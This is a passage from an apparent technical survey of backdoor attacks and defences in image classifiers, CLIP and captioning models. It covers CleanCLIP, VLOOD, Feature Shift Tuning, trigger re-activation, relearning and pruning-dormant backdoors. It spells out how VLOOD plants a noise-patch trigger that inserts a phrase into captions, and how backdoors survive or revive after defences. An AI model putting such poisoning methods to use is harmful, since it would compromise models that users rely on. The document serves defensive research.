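In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to models that compare images with text. They trained CLIP models on three million captioned web images from the CC3M dataset. They added a trigger to 1,500 of the images, and for three of the four attacks they replaced the captions with ones about a banana. In the fourth, a clean-label attack, they added the trigger to images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

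In the poisoned model, the embeddings of triggered images formed their own cluster. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between an image's embedding and that of its triggered copy as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they are perpendicular. With a blended trigger, the average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.4 in a clean one.

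CleanCLIP fine-tunes both encoders on 100,000 clean pairs, or 3.3% of the original data, with the loss

λ₁ × contrastive loss + λ₂ × within-modality loss

where both weights are normally 1. The contrastive loss is CLIP's original training loss. The within-modality loss compares images with images and texts with texts. For image i in a batch it is

−log [ exp(Iᵢ · Ĩᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(Iᵢ · Ĩₖ / τ) ]

Here Iᵢ is the image's embedding, Ĩᵢ is the embedding of a strongly altered version of the image, and τ is the temperature. The loss is low when an image's embedding is close to that of its own altered version and far from those of other images' altered versions. It is a consistency loss that also penalises a model for giving every image the same embedding.

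Bansal and colleagues also tested each loss alone. The table gives the ASR for each attack and the range of clean accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Accuracy is low throughout because the models were trained on three million image-text pairs, rather than the 400 million used for the original CLIP.

| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean-label | Clean accuracy |
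|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18–19% |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 18% |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18–19% |

Training on clean pairs with the contrastive loss kept the model useful but left the backdoor almost intact. The poisoned model already matched clean images to their captions well, so this loss had little to correct. The within-modality loss removed the backdoor but also cut accuracy by a third. Bansal and colleagues found the same difference in the embeddings, where the average distance was 1.58 after contrastive fine-tuning and 0.57 after CleanCLIP. The within-modality loss is therefore the part of CleanCLIP that removes the backdoor. The contrastive loss maintains clean behaviour, and its main effect is to restore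 the lost accuracy.

They then poisoned the public CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, which is closer to what a real attacker would do. CleanCLIP, now using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, so the attack still worked on about one image in six. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

The amount of clean data mattered most for patch triggers. The patch's attack success rate was 53.00% with 10,000 pairs, 50.32% with 50,000 and 10.46% with 100,000. If all three runs lasted the default ten epochs, the largest set also gave the model ten times as many update steps as the smallest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training.

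Another experiment gives stronger support to the view that matching clean behaviour removes a backdoor. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, using 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and no consistency loss. The attack success rate was 0% for three attacks and 0.17% for the fourth, with clean accuracy around 41%. Clean labels were enough here, but the training used ten times CleanCLIP's default learning rate and produced a classifier for only one task.

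### Why CleanCLIP fails on some models and triggers

*Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) found that CleanCLIP's success depends on the loss used in pre-training. The researchers trained models on poisoned sets of three and six million image-text pairs, some with the contrastive loss alone and some with a within-modality loss as well. CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from the models trained with the contrastive loss alone, but even with extensive tuning, it couldn't clean the others without a large drop in accuracy.

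A plausible explanation is that the second group had already learned to satisfy both of CleanCLIP's losses with the backdoor in place. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used both losses during the poisoned training, the ASR was still 90.72% for the patch, 99.16% for the blended trigger and 88.42% for WaNet. A model can therefore have a low within-modality loss on clean data and still have a working backdoor. Adding the within-modality loss generally makes models more accurate, so the remedy implied by Verma and colleagues' results, training with the contrastive loss alone, means accepting lower accuracy. Models trained that way were also the only ones CleanCLIP could clean when a few poisoned pairs remained in the cleaning data.

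Verma and colleagues describe cleaning as successful when the ASR is at most 5% and accuracy is intact. Three of the four CleanCLIP results in the table do not meet this standard.

Singh and colleagues went further and argued that CleanCLIP doesn't clean because of its loss at all. Part of their evidence is the striped patch from the previous section, which survived even a very heavy within-modality loss. The rest comes from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They kept the loss the same and ran CleanCLIP for five epochs at three rates:

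- At 0.00001, the ASR of the striped patch was 89.1% and clean accuracy 55.5%.
- At 0.00002, the ASR was 62.3% and accuracy 53.0%.
- At 0.00003, the ASR was 16.8% and accuracy 49.8%.

They conclude that the backdoor disappears when training moves the weights far enough from the poisoned model in any direction, and that the drop in accuracy is a sign of this movement. The same explanation would fit the aggressive fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and the labelled ImageNet images.

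This goes too far as a general claim about CleanCLIP. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, adding the within-modality loss reduced the patch's ASR from 99.8% to 10.46%, and strengthening that loss steadily lowered the ASR of a blended trigger. Their patch was random noise, and Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP's image alterations include something similar. Singh and colleagues used stripes, which are unlike any of those alterations. If they are right, both sets of results agree with the earlier formula for consistency losses, in which only the general movement of the weights can weaken the backdoor when the alterations don't activate the trigger detector.

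CleanCLIP's reported performance also depends on the settings each team chooses. The BadCLIP paper, which introduced an attack that optimises its trigger against the model, reported an ASR of 89.6% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues used different settings and got 40.1% with almost the same accuracy. An ASR for CleanCLIP is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding learning rate and accuracy.

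Their remedy, Perturb and Recover, pushes the model's features away from their poisoned state, as described earlier. It did better than CleanCLIP on every trigger they tried, but some backdoors still worked. On a CLIP model with a different image encoder, a vision transformer, the ASR of the striped patch was 50.1% after Perturb and Recover, compared with 86.8% after CleanCLIP. For a pattern of faint triangles, the figures were 15.9% and 91.4%. When the task was to retrieve captions instead of classes, the ASR of the triangles was still 91.5% after Perturb and Recover.

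This is a problem for both the optimistic view and CleanCLIP. Perturb and Recover has no clean reference model and does not train the features to resemble anything clean. It uses the clean pairs mainly to keep the model useful while the features change.

Doubts about fine-tuning remain in later work. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) say that defences that fine-tune the whole CLIP model offer "only marginal resistance" to the best attacks and often reduce accuracy when clean data are scarce. They propose tuning a prompt for each class instead.

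### VLOOD, an attack that erased its own backdoor

The most striking result in favour of preservation losses comes from VLOOD, an attack by Lyu and colleagues. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) also presents it as an attack. VLOOD is designed to poison a captioning model when the attacker has the model but not its training data. It adds the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" to the captions of triggered images.

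In the relevant experiment, the attacker starts with a clean BLIP-2 model and 3,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, then makes a poisoned copy of each pair by pasting a 20×20-pixel patch of noise at a random position in the image and adding the phrase to the caption. Training on the 3,000 clean and 3,000 poisoned pairs changes only the Q-Former, BLIP-2's adapter. The test images come from Flickr8k, another captioned photo dataset.

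Lyu and colleagues' VLOOD adds two losses to the ordinary captioning error. The first, Clean Knowledge Preservation (CKP), applies the previous section's preservation loss to word probabilities, with the original clean model as a frozen teacher.

They call the second Conceptual Consistency Preservation (CCP). In spite of its name, it is not a consistency loss in the sense used so far, because it doesn't compare two versions of an image. It acts only on poisoned examples. For each word it measures the distance between the embedding the model predicts and the embedding of the correct word, averages these distances to get S, and applies

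CCP = 1 / (1 + exp(−S))

The "correct" caption here is the poisoned one, which describes the image and contains the attacker's phrase. CCP therefore helps the attack by rewarding the model for inserting the phrase while keeping the rest of the caption accurate.

A weight λ balances the two halves of the objective:

(1 − λ) × (clean captioning error + CKP) + λ × (poisoned captioning error + CCP)

After each epoch, training raises λ if the model does better on clean examples than on poisoned ones and lowers it if the model does worse, so the task the model is worse at gets more weight.

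Lyu and colleagues tested these parts separately. In the table, the second column is the ASR and the third is the share of clean images whose captions also contained the phrase. They removed the phrase before computing CIDEr on triggered images. The clean model they started from scored 113.5 on CIDEr.

| Training objective | ASR on triggered images | Phrase on clean images | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, triggered |
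|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning loss | 99.9% | 62.7% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| Ordinary + CKP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| Ordinary + CCP | 99.9% | 85.2% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| Ordinary + CKP + CCP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.1 | 111.6 |
| Ordinary + changing weights | 99.9% | 0.0% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| All parts (VLOOD) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

With the ordinary loss, the phrase appeared on 99.9% of triggered images. Adding CKP reduced this to zero, and the model's captions for clean images were as good as before the attack. Lyu and colleagues call this an "overly strong backdoor washing effect" and treated it as a fault to correct. Adding CCP left the ASR at zero. The attack worked again only when they let the weights change.

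The full attack still contains CKP, so this loss does not always erase backdoors. The outcome depends on its weight relative to the poisoned examples, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' anchoring loss. The effect of λ's starting value supports this. VLOOD's main results start from λ = 1, which gives CKP no weight at the beginning, and training converged in three epochs. When λ started at 0.2, training took 18 epochs to converge, but the ASR still reached 99.8%.

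### Why the backdoor disappeared

The two-class example predicts that a preservation loss on clean images leaves the trigger weight unchanged, but here it removed the backdoor. The third column of the table suggests this happened because the backdoor depended only partly on the trigger. The model trained with the ordinary loss put the attacker's phrase on 62.7% of clean images, while the clean teacher hardly ever produces it. CKP therefore had a large error to correct on clean images, and correcting it made the phrase less likely on all images, including triggered ones.

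If this explanation is right, the result depends on the backdoor activating on clean images. The same loss would have much less to correct in a finished backdoor that stayed inactive on them. The full attack supports this explanation, because when Lyu and colleagues replaced CKP there with a second copy of the clean captioning error, the phrase appeared on 98.3% of clean images. In the full attack, CKP therefore makes the backdoor selective and so harder to notice.

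The exact figures deserve some caution. In another run, Lyu and colleagues replaced both CKP and CCP with copies of the ordinary errors, and the phrase appeared on 98.5% of clean images. As written, that objective is twice the one in the "ordinary + changing weights" row, where the figure was zero. Doubling a loss should make little difference, so either the runs differed in some other way or the results vary a lot by chance. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across runs.

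### What VLOOD implies for a defender

VLOOD used a clean reference model from the start of training on the poisoned examples, so it is a way to prevent a backdoor rather than remove an existing one. The closest real-world case is a company that fine-tunes a trusted captioning model on untrusted data and keeps a frozen copy of the original as a reference.

Even that company would differ from VLOOD's attacker, who knew which half of the data was clean and applied CKP only there. The company would have to apply the penalty to all of its data, which could help it. The clean reference captions a triggered image without the phrase, so the penalty would directly oppose the backdoor, as the slope of +0.86 did in the earlier example. But the penalty would also hold the model back from learning what the company wanted to teach it. VLOOD also poisoned half of its training examples, whereas Singh and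 colleagues put the usual share below 1%, and a rarer trigger might leave a different kind of backdoor.

Someone who receives a finished poisoned model is in a worse position, because its backdoor is already selective and its clean captions may already match those of the original. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether CKP could remove a backdoor from such a model. The two defences they tested try to filter out poisoned data, and neither reduced the ASR below 99.9%. One of them, Beatrix, detected only 3.57% of the poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues later took up the separate problem of purifying finished captioning models. Even if the ASR falls to zero, the backdoor may be dormant rather than removed.

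The ablation also does not show whether out-of-distribution data helps or hinders CKP, because Lyu and colleagues did not repeat it with attack data from Flickr8k itself. The shift from COCO to Flickr8k did not disable the trigger by itself, since the full attack succeeded on 99.9% of the same Flickr8k images. But both datasets consist of everyday photographs with captions written by people, so an adapter trained on COCO and tested on Flickr8k faces a much smaller shift than one tested on paintings, X-rays or satellite images.

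## The case that these defences suppress a backdoor without removing it

A network may retain most of what it learned about the trigger even if its attack success rate (ASR) is low after a defence. Several research groups argue that this usually happens after purification, and that the backdoor can return.

Some attackers build dormant backdoors on purpose. Users often prune a network, deleting its least important parts to make it smaller and faster. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion*, Yang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose backdoor was designed to appear only after pruning. Its ASR was 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after 50% pruning. A buyer who measured ASR only before pruning would have judged the network clean. Researchers dispute whether ordinary defences also leave ordinary backdoors dormant.

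### Three meanings of removal

"Removed" can mean that the original trigger fails, that similar triggers also fail, or that the model can't quickly relearn the backdoor. The standard test measures the attack success rate (ASR) for the original trigger only. To test similar triggers, a tester searches for small changes to the original that bring the ASR back up. To test relearning, a tester briefly trains the defended model on a few poisoned examples and measures how fast the ASR rises.

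A defence can pass the standard test but fail the others. In the two-class example, halving the trigger weight left the familiar image with a margin of 1 when the trigger was present, so the original trigger failed. But an altered trigger will succeed if it lowers the margin by slightly more than one further point, whereas in a network with no backdoor it would have to lower the margin by more than four. Relearning the backdoor is also easier, because training has to raise the trigger weight to just above 4 from 3 rather than from 0.

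Even a clean network can fail either test, because a large enough change to an image can fool almost any classifier, and enough poisoned training will give any network a backdoor. Both tests therefore need a never-poisoned network for comparison. The search for a nearby trigger also differs from the form of trigger shift that builds new triggers from the training trigger without consulting the defended model.

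### Feature Shift Tuning and the poisoning rate

Feature shift tuning, one of the defences central to this dispute, came from an attempt to explain why ordinary fine-tuning gives uneven results. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers at rates from 0.5% to 20%, then retrained either the whole network or only its last layer on clean images. Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above, where retraining the last layer brought every attack's ASR below 5% and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

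Both methods mostly failed at lower poisoning rates, where the network had learned the backdoor from fewer examples. With 1% of the data poisoned, a patch trigger still had an ASR of 100% after retraining the last layer and 99.83% after fine-tuning the whole network.

Min and colleagues explain this by the network's features, the numbers its last layer receives. They plotted the features of images with a blended trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from genuine images of the target class. The last layer had learned to assign this cluster to the target class, and retraining that layer could break the link. At 1%, the triggered images lay among the genuine target images. If a frog with a trigger has the features of an aeroplane, a last layer that classifies aeroplanes correctly will also classify the frog as an aeroplane.

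The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and show a single attack, so they are weak evidence by themselves. An experiment by Min and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They gave the network a random last layer, froze that layer and trained everything before it, which forced the features to change. Across four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.91% after retraining the last layer. Forcing the features to change also reduced clean accuracy from 94.68% to 91.81%.

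Feature Shift Tuning tries to keep the change in features without losing as much accuracy. It also starts from a random last layer, but trains the whole network to minimise

classification error + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here w is the new last layer's weights, w₀ the poisoned network's, and α the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies matching weights and sums the results, so it is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. The penalty therefore turns w away from w₀, whereas a preservation loss keeps a model close to a trusted one. Fixing the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty by making the weights very large. The features then have to change to suit a last layer that weights them differently.

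Feature Shift Tuning reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 87.81% to 0.52%, using 2% of the training data as its clean set and ten epochs of training. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 93.07%. On traffic signs, the average ASR fell from 82.13% to 0.41%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it fell from 95.41% to 0.19%, but accuracy dropped from 85.22% to 79.67%.

Min and colleagues also tested Feature Shift Tuning against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features. The defence cut the attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 83.03% to 1.37%. Adaptive-Blend wasn't designed to defeat Feature Shift Tuning in particular, but to defeat defences that rely on separate clusters. Still, it should have been a hard case by Min and colleagues' explanation. All these results concern the original trigger.

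### The re-activation study

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined Feature Shift Tuning, neural attention distillation (NAD) and four other defences for classifiers:

- Neural Cleanse (NC) reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.
- i-BAU and SAU train the network to resist worst-case alterations of its inputs.
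- FT-SAM is fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss is flat.

To measure how much of a backdoor remains, they introduced the backdoor existence coefficient. Computing it requires the poisoned network, the defended version, a clean network and a set of triggered images. In each layer, the researcher first picks out the poisoned network's backdoor neurons, those whose activations the trigger changes most. The next step is to record how the same neurons respond to the triggered images in all three networks. A standard measure called centred kernel alignment then scores the similarity S between two networks' responses, from 0 to 1. The coefficient is

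average over layers of [ S(defended, poisoned) − S(clean, poisoned) ] / [ 1 − S(clean, poisoned) ]

Subtracting the clean network's score removes the similarity to the poisoned network that any clean network would have. Suppose that in one layer the clean network scores 0.4 against the poisoned one and the defended network scores 0.85. The layer's value is then (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the neurons respond as in the clean network, and 1 means they respond as in the poisoned one.

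The coefficient stayed high in the defended networks even where the ASR was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues plot the values and describe them as relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU and notably high for Feature Shift Tuning. They suggest that Feature Shift Tuning mainly cuts the connection at the last layer, which it replaces, while the earlier layers still respond to the trigger. This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' account of shifted features, but the coefficient averages over all layers, so both accounts could be right if the features change mostly in the last few layers.

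A high coefficient doesn't prove that the backdoor could work again, because a network might detect a trigger but not use it. OrthoPurify, another defence, comes with a measure of what survives in the weights. Zhu and colleagues instead tested whether a slightly altered trigger would work, with each pixel changed by at most 5% of its range. The table gives average ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. In one test the attacker could read the defended network's weights, and in the other the attacker could only send it images and see its scores.

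| Network | Original trigger | Altered trigger, attacker has the weights | Altered trigger, attacker has queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| Never poisoned | – | 85.00% | 56.98% |

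(NC's average for the original trigger is high because it left the ASR of four of the seven attacks unchanged. It alters a network only if it judges that the network has a backdoor.)

The bottom row greatly weakens the CIFAR-10 result. Altered triggers succeeded 85% of the time against networks that never had a backdoor, compared with 93.92% on average against defended ones. With queries only, the difference was three points. Most of these successes are therefore weak evidence of a surviving backdoor, because a change of this size can also fool a clean CIFAR-10 classifier.

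The evidence is better on Tiny-ImageNet. When the attacker had the weights, the altered triggers succeeded on 71.04% of images in defended networks and 39.76% in clean ones. When the attacker could only query the network, the rates were 40.81% and 14.02%. Zhu and colleagues also found that, for most attacks, networks with a higher coefficient were easier to re-activate. Their data support the claim that defended networks are more fragile than clean ones, but don't justify counting every success as the return of the original backdoor.

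Altered triggers also worked on CLIP. CleanCLIP had reduced the average ASR of four attacks from 92.57% to 26.84%, and altering the triggers raised it to 80.46%. The attacker computed the changes without knowing the final task, but they worked on ImageNet photographs. But the comparison with clean networks covers only classifiers, so it is unclear how much of this rise depends on the backdoor.

Adding random noise to every query gave limited protection. With noise of up to 5% of the pixel range, the query-only attack still succeeded on 57% to 75% of images against the four defences tested, and clean accuracy fell to about 70% or less.

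### How quickly purified models relearn

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues, the group that developed Feature Shift Tuning, tested whether networks purified by it and four other defences would relearn the backdoor. They trained the networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned, fewer than 1% of the number the attacker had originally used. ASR returned to about 85% on average for Feature Shift Tuning and to about 82% for ANP, a pruning defence. Networks purified by the other three defences also relearned the backdoor quickly.

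Clean networks kept a low attack success rate under the same training. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the backdoor survived than the re-activation results on CIFAR-10, where the attack also succeeded on clean networks.

Min and colleagues added a second comparison, exact purification, which assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can fine-tune on real triggered images with their correct labels. In the two-class example, such images have full trigger strength, so training acts directly on the trigger weight. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, exact purification reduced the average ASR to 1.34%, and it was still only 2.22% after the relearning test. A network can therefore lose a backdoor in this stricter sense, but this method requires knowledge of the trigger, which defenders usually lack.

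The relearning test requires changing the defended network's weights, which an outside attacker normally can't do. A company could still restore the backdoor by accident if it purified a model and then fine-tuned it on new data containing a few poisoned images. Min and colleagues also developed their own altered triggers, which work without changing the weights. These raised the ASR of five purified CIFAR-10 networks by 66.13 points on average. The first version also fooled clean networks, as the triggers in the re-activation study did, so they added a penalty for success against an exactly purified network. The final version had little effect on clean networks, which makes it a better test of whether a nearby trigger can revive the backdoor. When the attacker prepared the triggers against a different defence from the one in use, the average ASR was 32.1%.

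They explain the relearning by how near the purified weights lie to the poisoned ones. Take a mixture of the two networks:

mixed weights = (1 − s) × poisoned weights + s × purified weights

At s = 1 the mixture is the purified network, and lowering s moves it towards the poisoned one. For most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) had risen by more than 20 percentage points once poisoned weights made up over half of the mixture. After exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until they made up more than 80%. On this account, the usual defences stop at the first weights where the trigger fails, and a little training on poisoned data moves the network back to weights where the trigger works.

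The proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each update at a point part of the way back to the poisoned network, then applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so there is more error to correct. The method needs triggered images, which it gets from BTI-DBF, a defence that reconstructs an approximate trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoned data, the average ASR was 2.24% after purification and 4.55% after the relearning test. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and the ASR for the sample-specific trigger ISSBA reached 14.26%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet.

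Relearning was still a problem two years later. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on ANP, SAU and BTI-DBF in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, and the ASR returned to above 80% in most cases. They also criticised Path-Aware Minimization for relying on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor's features overlap with those of normal recognition.

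They define complete unlearning as removing all backdoor effects while keeping clean performance close to that of a clean model. They argue that to approach this, the corrective training must align with the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task. In the two-class example, this means changing the trigger weight and leaving the content evidence alone, which a preservation loss on strictly clean images can't do by itself. Their defence, BI-BAU, searches for changes to an image that resemble the backdoor's features but keep the image's main content. They report that after BI-BAU, the attack success rate stays low under re-activation attacks.

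### Distance-Driven Detoxification

If nearness to the poisoned weights is the problem, a defender can try to maximise the distance from them. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2025) takes this approach after finding that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early. When the researchers continued in a straight line from the poisoned weights past the fine-tuned ones, the ASR dropped sharply and the loss on clean images hardly rose.

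The defence therefore looks for weights θ that solve

maximise distance(θ, θ₀), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

where θ₀ is the poisoned weights. In practice it minimises

−distance + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10 in the main experiments. A clean loss of 0.1 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of roughly 90%. While the loss is below that limit, the second term is zero and training does nothing but increase the distance. By default the distance covers only the last layer, whose overall length stays fixed so that training can't gain distance just by scaling the weights up.

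This is closer to Feature Shift Tuning than it looks. When w and w₀ have the same length,

‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so increasing the distance is the same as decreasing the inner product that Feature Shift Tuning penalises. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* accordingly describes Feature Shift Tuning as a special case. The main differences are the limit on clean loss, which leaves training free to keep moving, and the option of measuring distance in other layers.

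Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average ASR from 96.91% to 0.46%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.86% and SAU to 1.04%. Clean accuracy was 91.93%, slightly higher than before the defence. On traffic signs, the average ASR fell from 90.89% to 0.10%. The defence was somewhat less effective on VGG19, another type of network, where the average ASR fell from 84.69% to 2.98%.

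The choice of λ matters more than these averages suggest. Raising it from 10 to 40 preserved accuracy better but increased the ASR of a blended trigger from 0.22% to 23.36%. A defender can measure accuracy but not ASR, so they could lose much of the protection without noticing.

The paper also tests an attacker who knows that the defence moves the weights away. Near the poisoned weights, the loss on the backdoor task rises by roughly

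½ × curvature × distance²

so an attacker can resist by training the backdoor into a flat region, where the curvature is low and the same distance does less damage. At the strongest setting, with a blended trigger, the ASR was 82.17% after ordinary fine-tuning, 91.93% after FT-SAM and 12.64% after Feature Shift Tuning. After Distance-Driven Detoxification it was 2.74%.

This is good evidence that the original trigger fails even when the attacker has prepared for this kind of defence. But the experiments don't test altered triggers or relearning. Relearning is the more important gap, because the defence's default version pushes the same layer in the same direction as Feature Shift Tuning, and relearning restored the ASR to about 85% against that method. The defence may move the weights far enough to do better, but the low ASR doesn't show whether it does.

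### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion* leaves distance aside and widens the gap that a trigger must overcome. After estimating the attacker's target class c, Yang and colleagues train on clean images with the loss

classification error + max(0, z_c − z_other + 3) + 0.25 × max(0, z_rival − z_true + 0.5)

The first two terms exclude images of class c. In the second term, which enforces the 3-point gap, z_c is the raw score for class c and z_other is the highest score among all other classes. The last term keeps the true class's score, z_true, at least half a point above every other class's score. Pruning follows, and ordinary fine-tuning then restores accuracy.

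Yang and colleagues also derive how wide the margin has to be. A trigger changes an image's features by some amount h. The resulting gain for class c over its strongest competitor b is at most

‖w_c − w_b‖ × ‖h‖

where w_c and w_b are the last-layer weights for the two classes. If the margin is at least as large as the greatest value of this product over all images, the trigger can't change any prediction to class c. The guarantee has a practical flaw, which they acknowledge: a defender without the trigger can't observe that greatest value. They chose 3 because it worked in their experiments. The value also depends on the trigger, so a margin wide enough for one may be too narrow for another, and training enforces the margin only on the defender's own clean images.

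Yang and colleagues found that the trigger changed the features less after the first stage than before it. In the two-class example, this corresponds to a smaller trigger weight, in addition to the increase in content evidence. A wider margin also made the defence more effective with a low learning rate and a patch trigger. Ordinary training left an ASR of 92.70%, and adding the second term reduced it to 69.57% with a required margin of 1 and to 4.84% with a margin of 10.

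With clean data equal to 1% of the test set, the full method reduced the average ASR of nine CIFAR-10 attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 94.18% to 0.68%. For the backdoor that appears only after pruning, the method reduced the ASR after 50% pruning from 99.99% to 1.54%, but the unpruned network lost about six percentage points of accuracy. On VGG16, the same kind of backdoor still had an ASR of 12.93% after 60% pruning.

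A low ASR could hide other errors, as in Huo and Wolter's tests. In a vision transformer defended against a blended trigger, the ASR was 0.91%, but the network classified only 67.58% of triggered images correctly, compared with 94.00% of clean ones. The blended picture may make the images harder to recognise, or the network may still be responding to it as a trigger. Testing a never-poisoned network on the same images would distinguish between these explanations.

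Most of these results again concern the original trigger. The pruning experiment goes further, because a dormant backdoor stayed inactive after a change that would otherwise have activated it. Yang and colleagues also say that their method prevents reactivation during later fine-tuning on clean images. This is a much easier test than the one Feature Shift Tuning failed, which used poisoned images. Their main experiments include no attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker would obviously aim to train a trigger that raises the target's score by far more than 3 points.

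## Whether the defender needs clean data from the same distribution

Most of the low attack success rates (ASRs) in the last two sections depended on clean images from the dataset the attacker had poisoned. A defender without such images can use images from elsewhere or rely on a published pretrained model. Tests of both options suggest that mismatched data reduces performance on clean inputs more often than it leaves the backdoor working. A poisoned pretrained model is a more serious problem than mismatched data.

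### Fine-tuning on another dataset

Early evidence comes from transfer learning, where a user adapts a network trained on one dataset to another. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after poisoning 10% of it. They then gave each network a new last layer and trained the whole network on clean images from CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The attacker's target class doesn't exist in the new task, so they checked whether the network still assigned triggered images to a single class.

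With a patch trigger and CIFAR-10 as the new data, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch and to 22.1% after 100. The paper's own variant, super-fine-tuning, reached 9.6% within three epochs, about chance level for ten equally common classes. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to a peak of 0.1 to disrupt the backdoor, then lowers it to recover accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse when the clean data matched the training data. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier on a clean version of its own training set, and a blended trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8% after 100 epochs. Changing the dataset also changed the task, which gave the network much larger errors to correct, so the comparison doesn't show that images from another dataset are better at removing backdoors. Super-fine-tuning on the matching data reduced the blended trigger's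 ASR to about 8%, which again suggests that how far the weights move matters more than which clean images are used.

An experiment with a poisoned image encoder supports this. The encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, and the new task was to classify images from STL-10, a set of larger photographs. When only the new classifier on top of the encoder was trained, the ASR was 99.8%. Training the whole network for one epoch reduced it to 12.7%.

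As the previous section described, further poisoned training can quickly reverse these low ASRs. After fine-tuning had cut a patch trigger's ASR to 7.3% in a CIFAR-10 classifier, two epochs of poisoned training brought it back to 93.5%. A never-poisoned network needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. Transfer learning doesn't help a defender who wants to keep the original classifier, because it produces a classifier for a different task.

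### Unlabelled images and a poisoned teacher

To preserve performance on the original task, the defender needs to know what the network should output for each image, and images from a different distribution may have no valid label. Pang and colleagues avoid labels by using the suspect network as the teacher. The student can't start as an exact copy of the teacher, because their outputs would already match and the distillation loss would be zero.

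The method depends on the images not activating the teacher's backdoor, which is less certain for unfamiliar images. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, some teachers passed on their backdoors through patches cut from one unrelated picture. Pang and colleagues used the varied photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, which are probably safer than such patches because fewer of them should be unfamiliar to the teacher. Still, with a poisoned teacher, mismatched data can affect ASR as well as accuracy. A defender with a clean reference avoids this particular risk.

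### How OrthoPurify uses a clean starting point

For captioning models, the clean reference can be the public adapter from before the suspect fine-tuning. OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues propose in their work on hijacked directions, uses this adapter and only 64 clean examples. (This is not the team behind Logit-Margin Repulsion.) It doesn't train the suspect model, and it uses the clean examples only to identify which weight changes ordinary fine-tuning would make.

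For each weight matrix in the adapter, the defender first computes the update that the suspect fine-tuning made:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_pretrained

OrthoPurify then uses singular value decomposition to rank the directions in the layer's input by how strongly the update changes the layer's response to them, and keeps the top ten.

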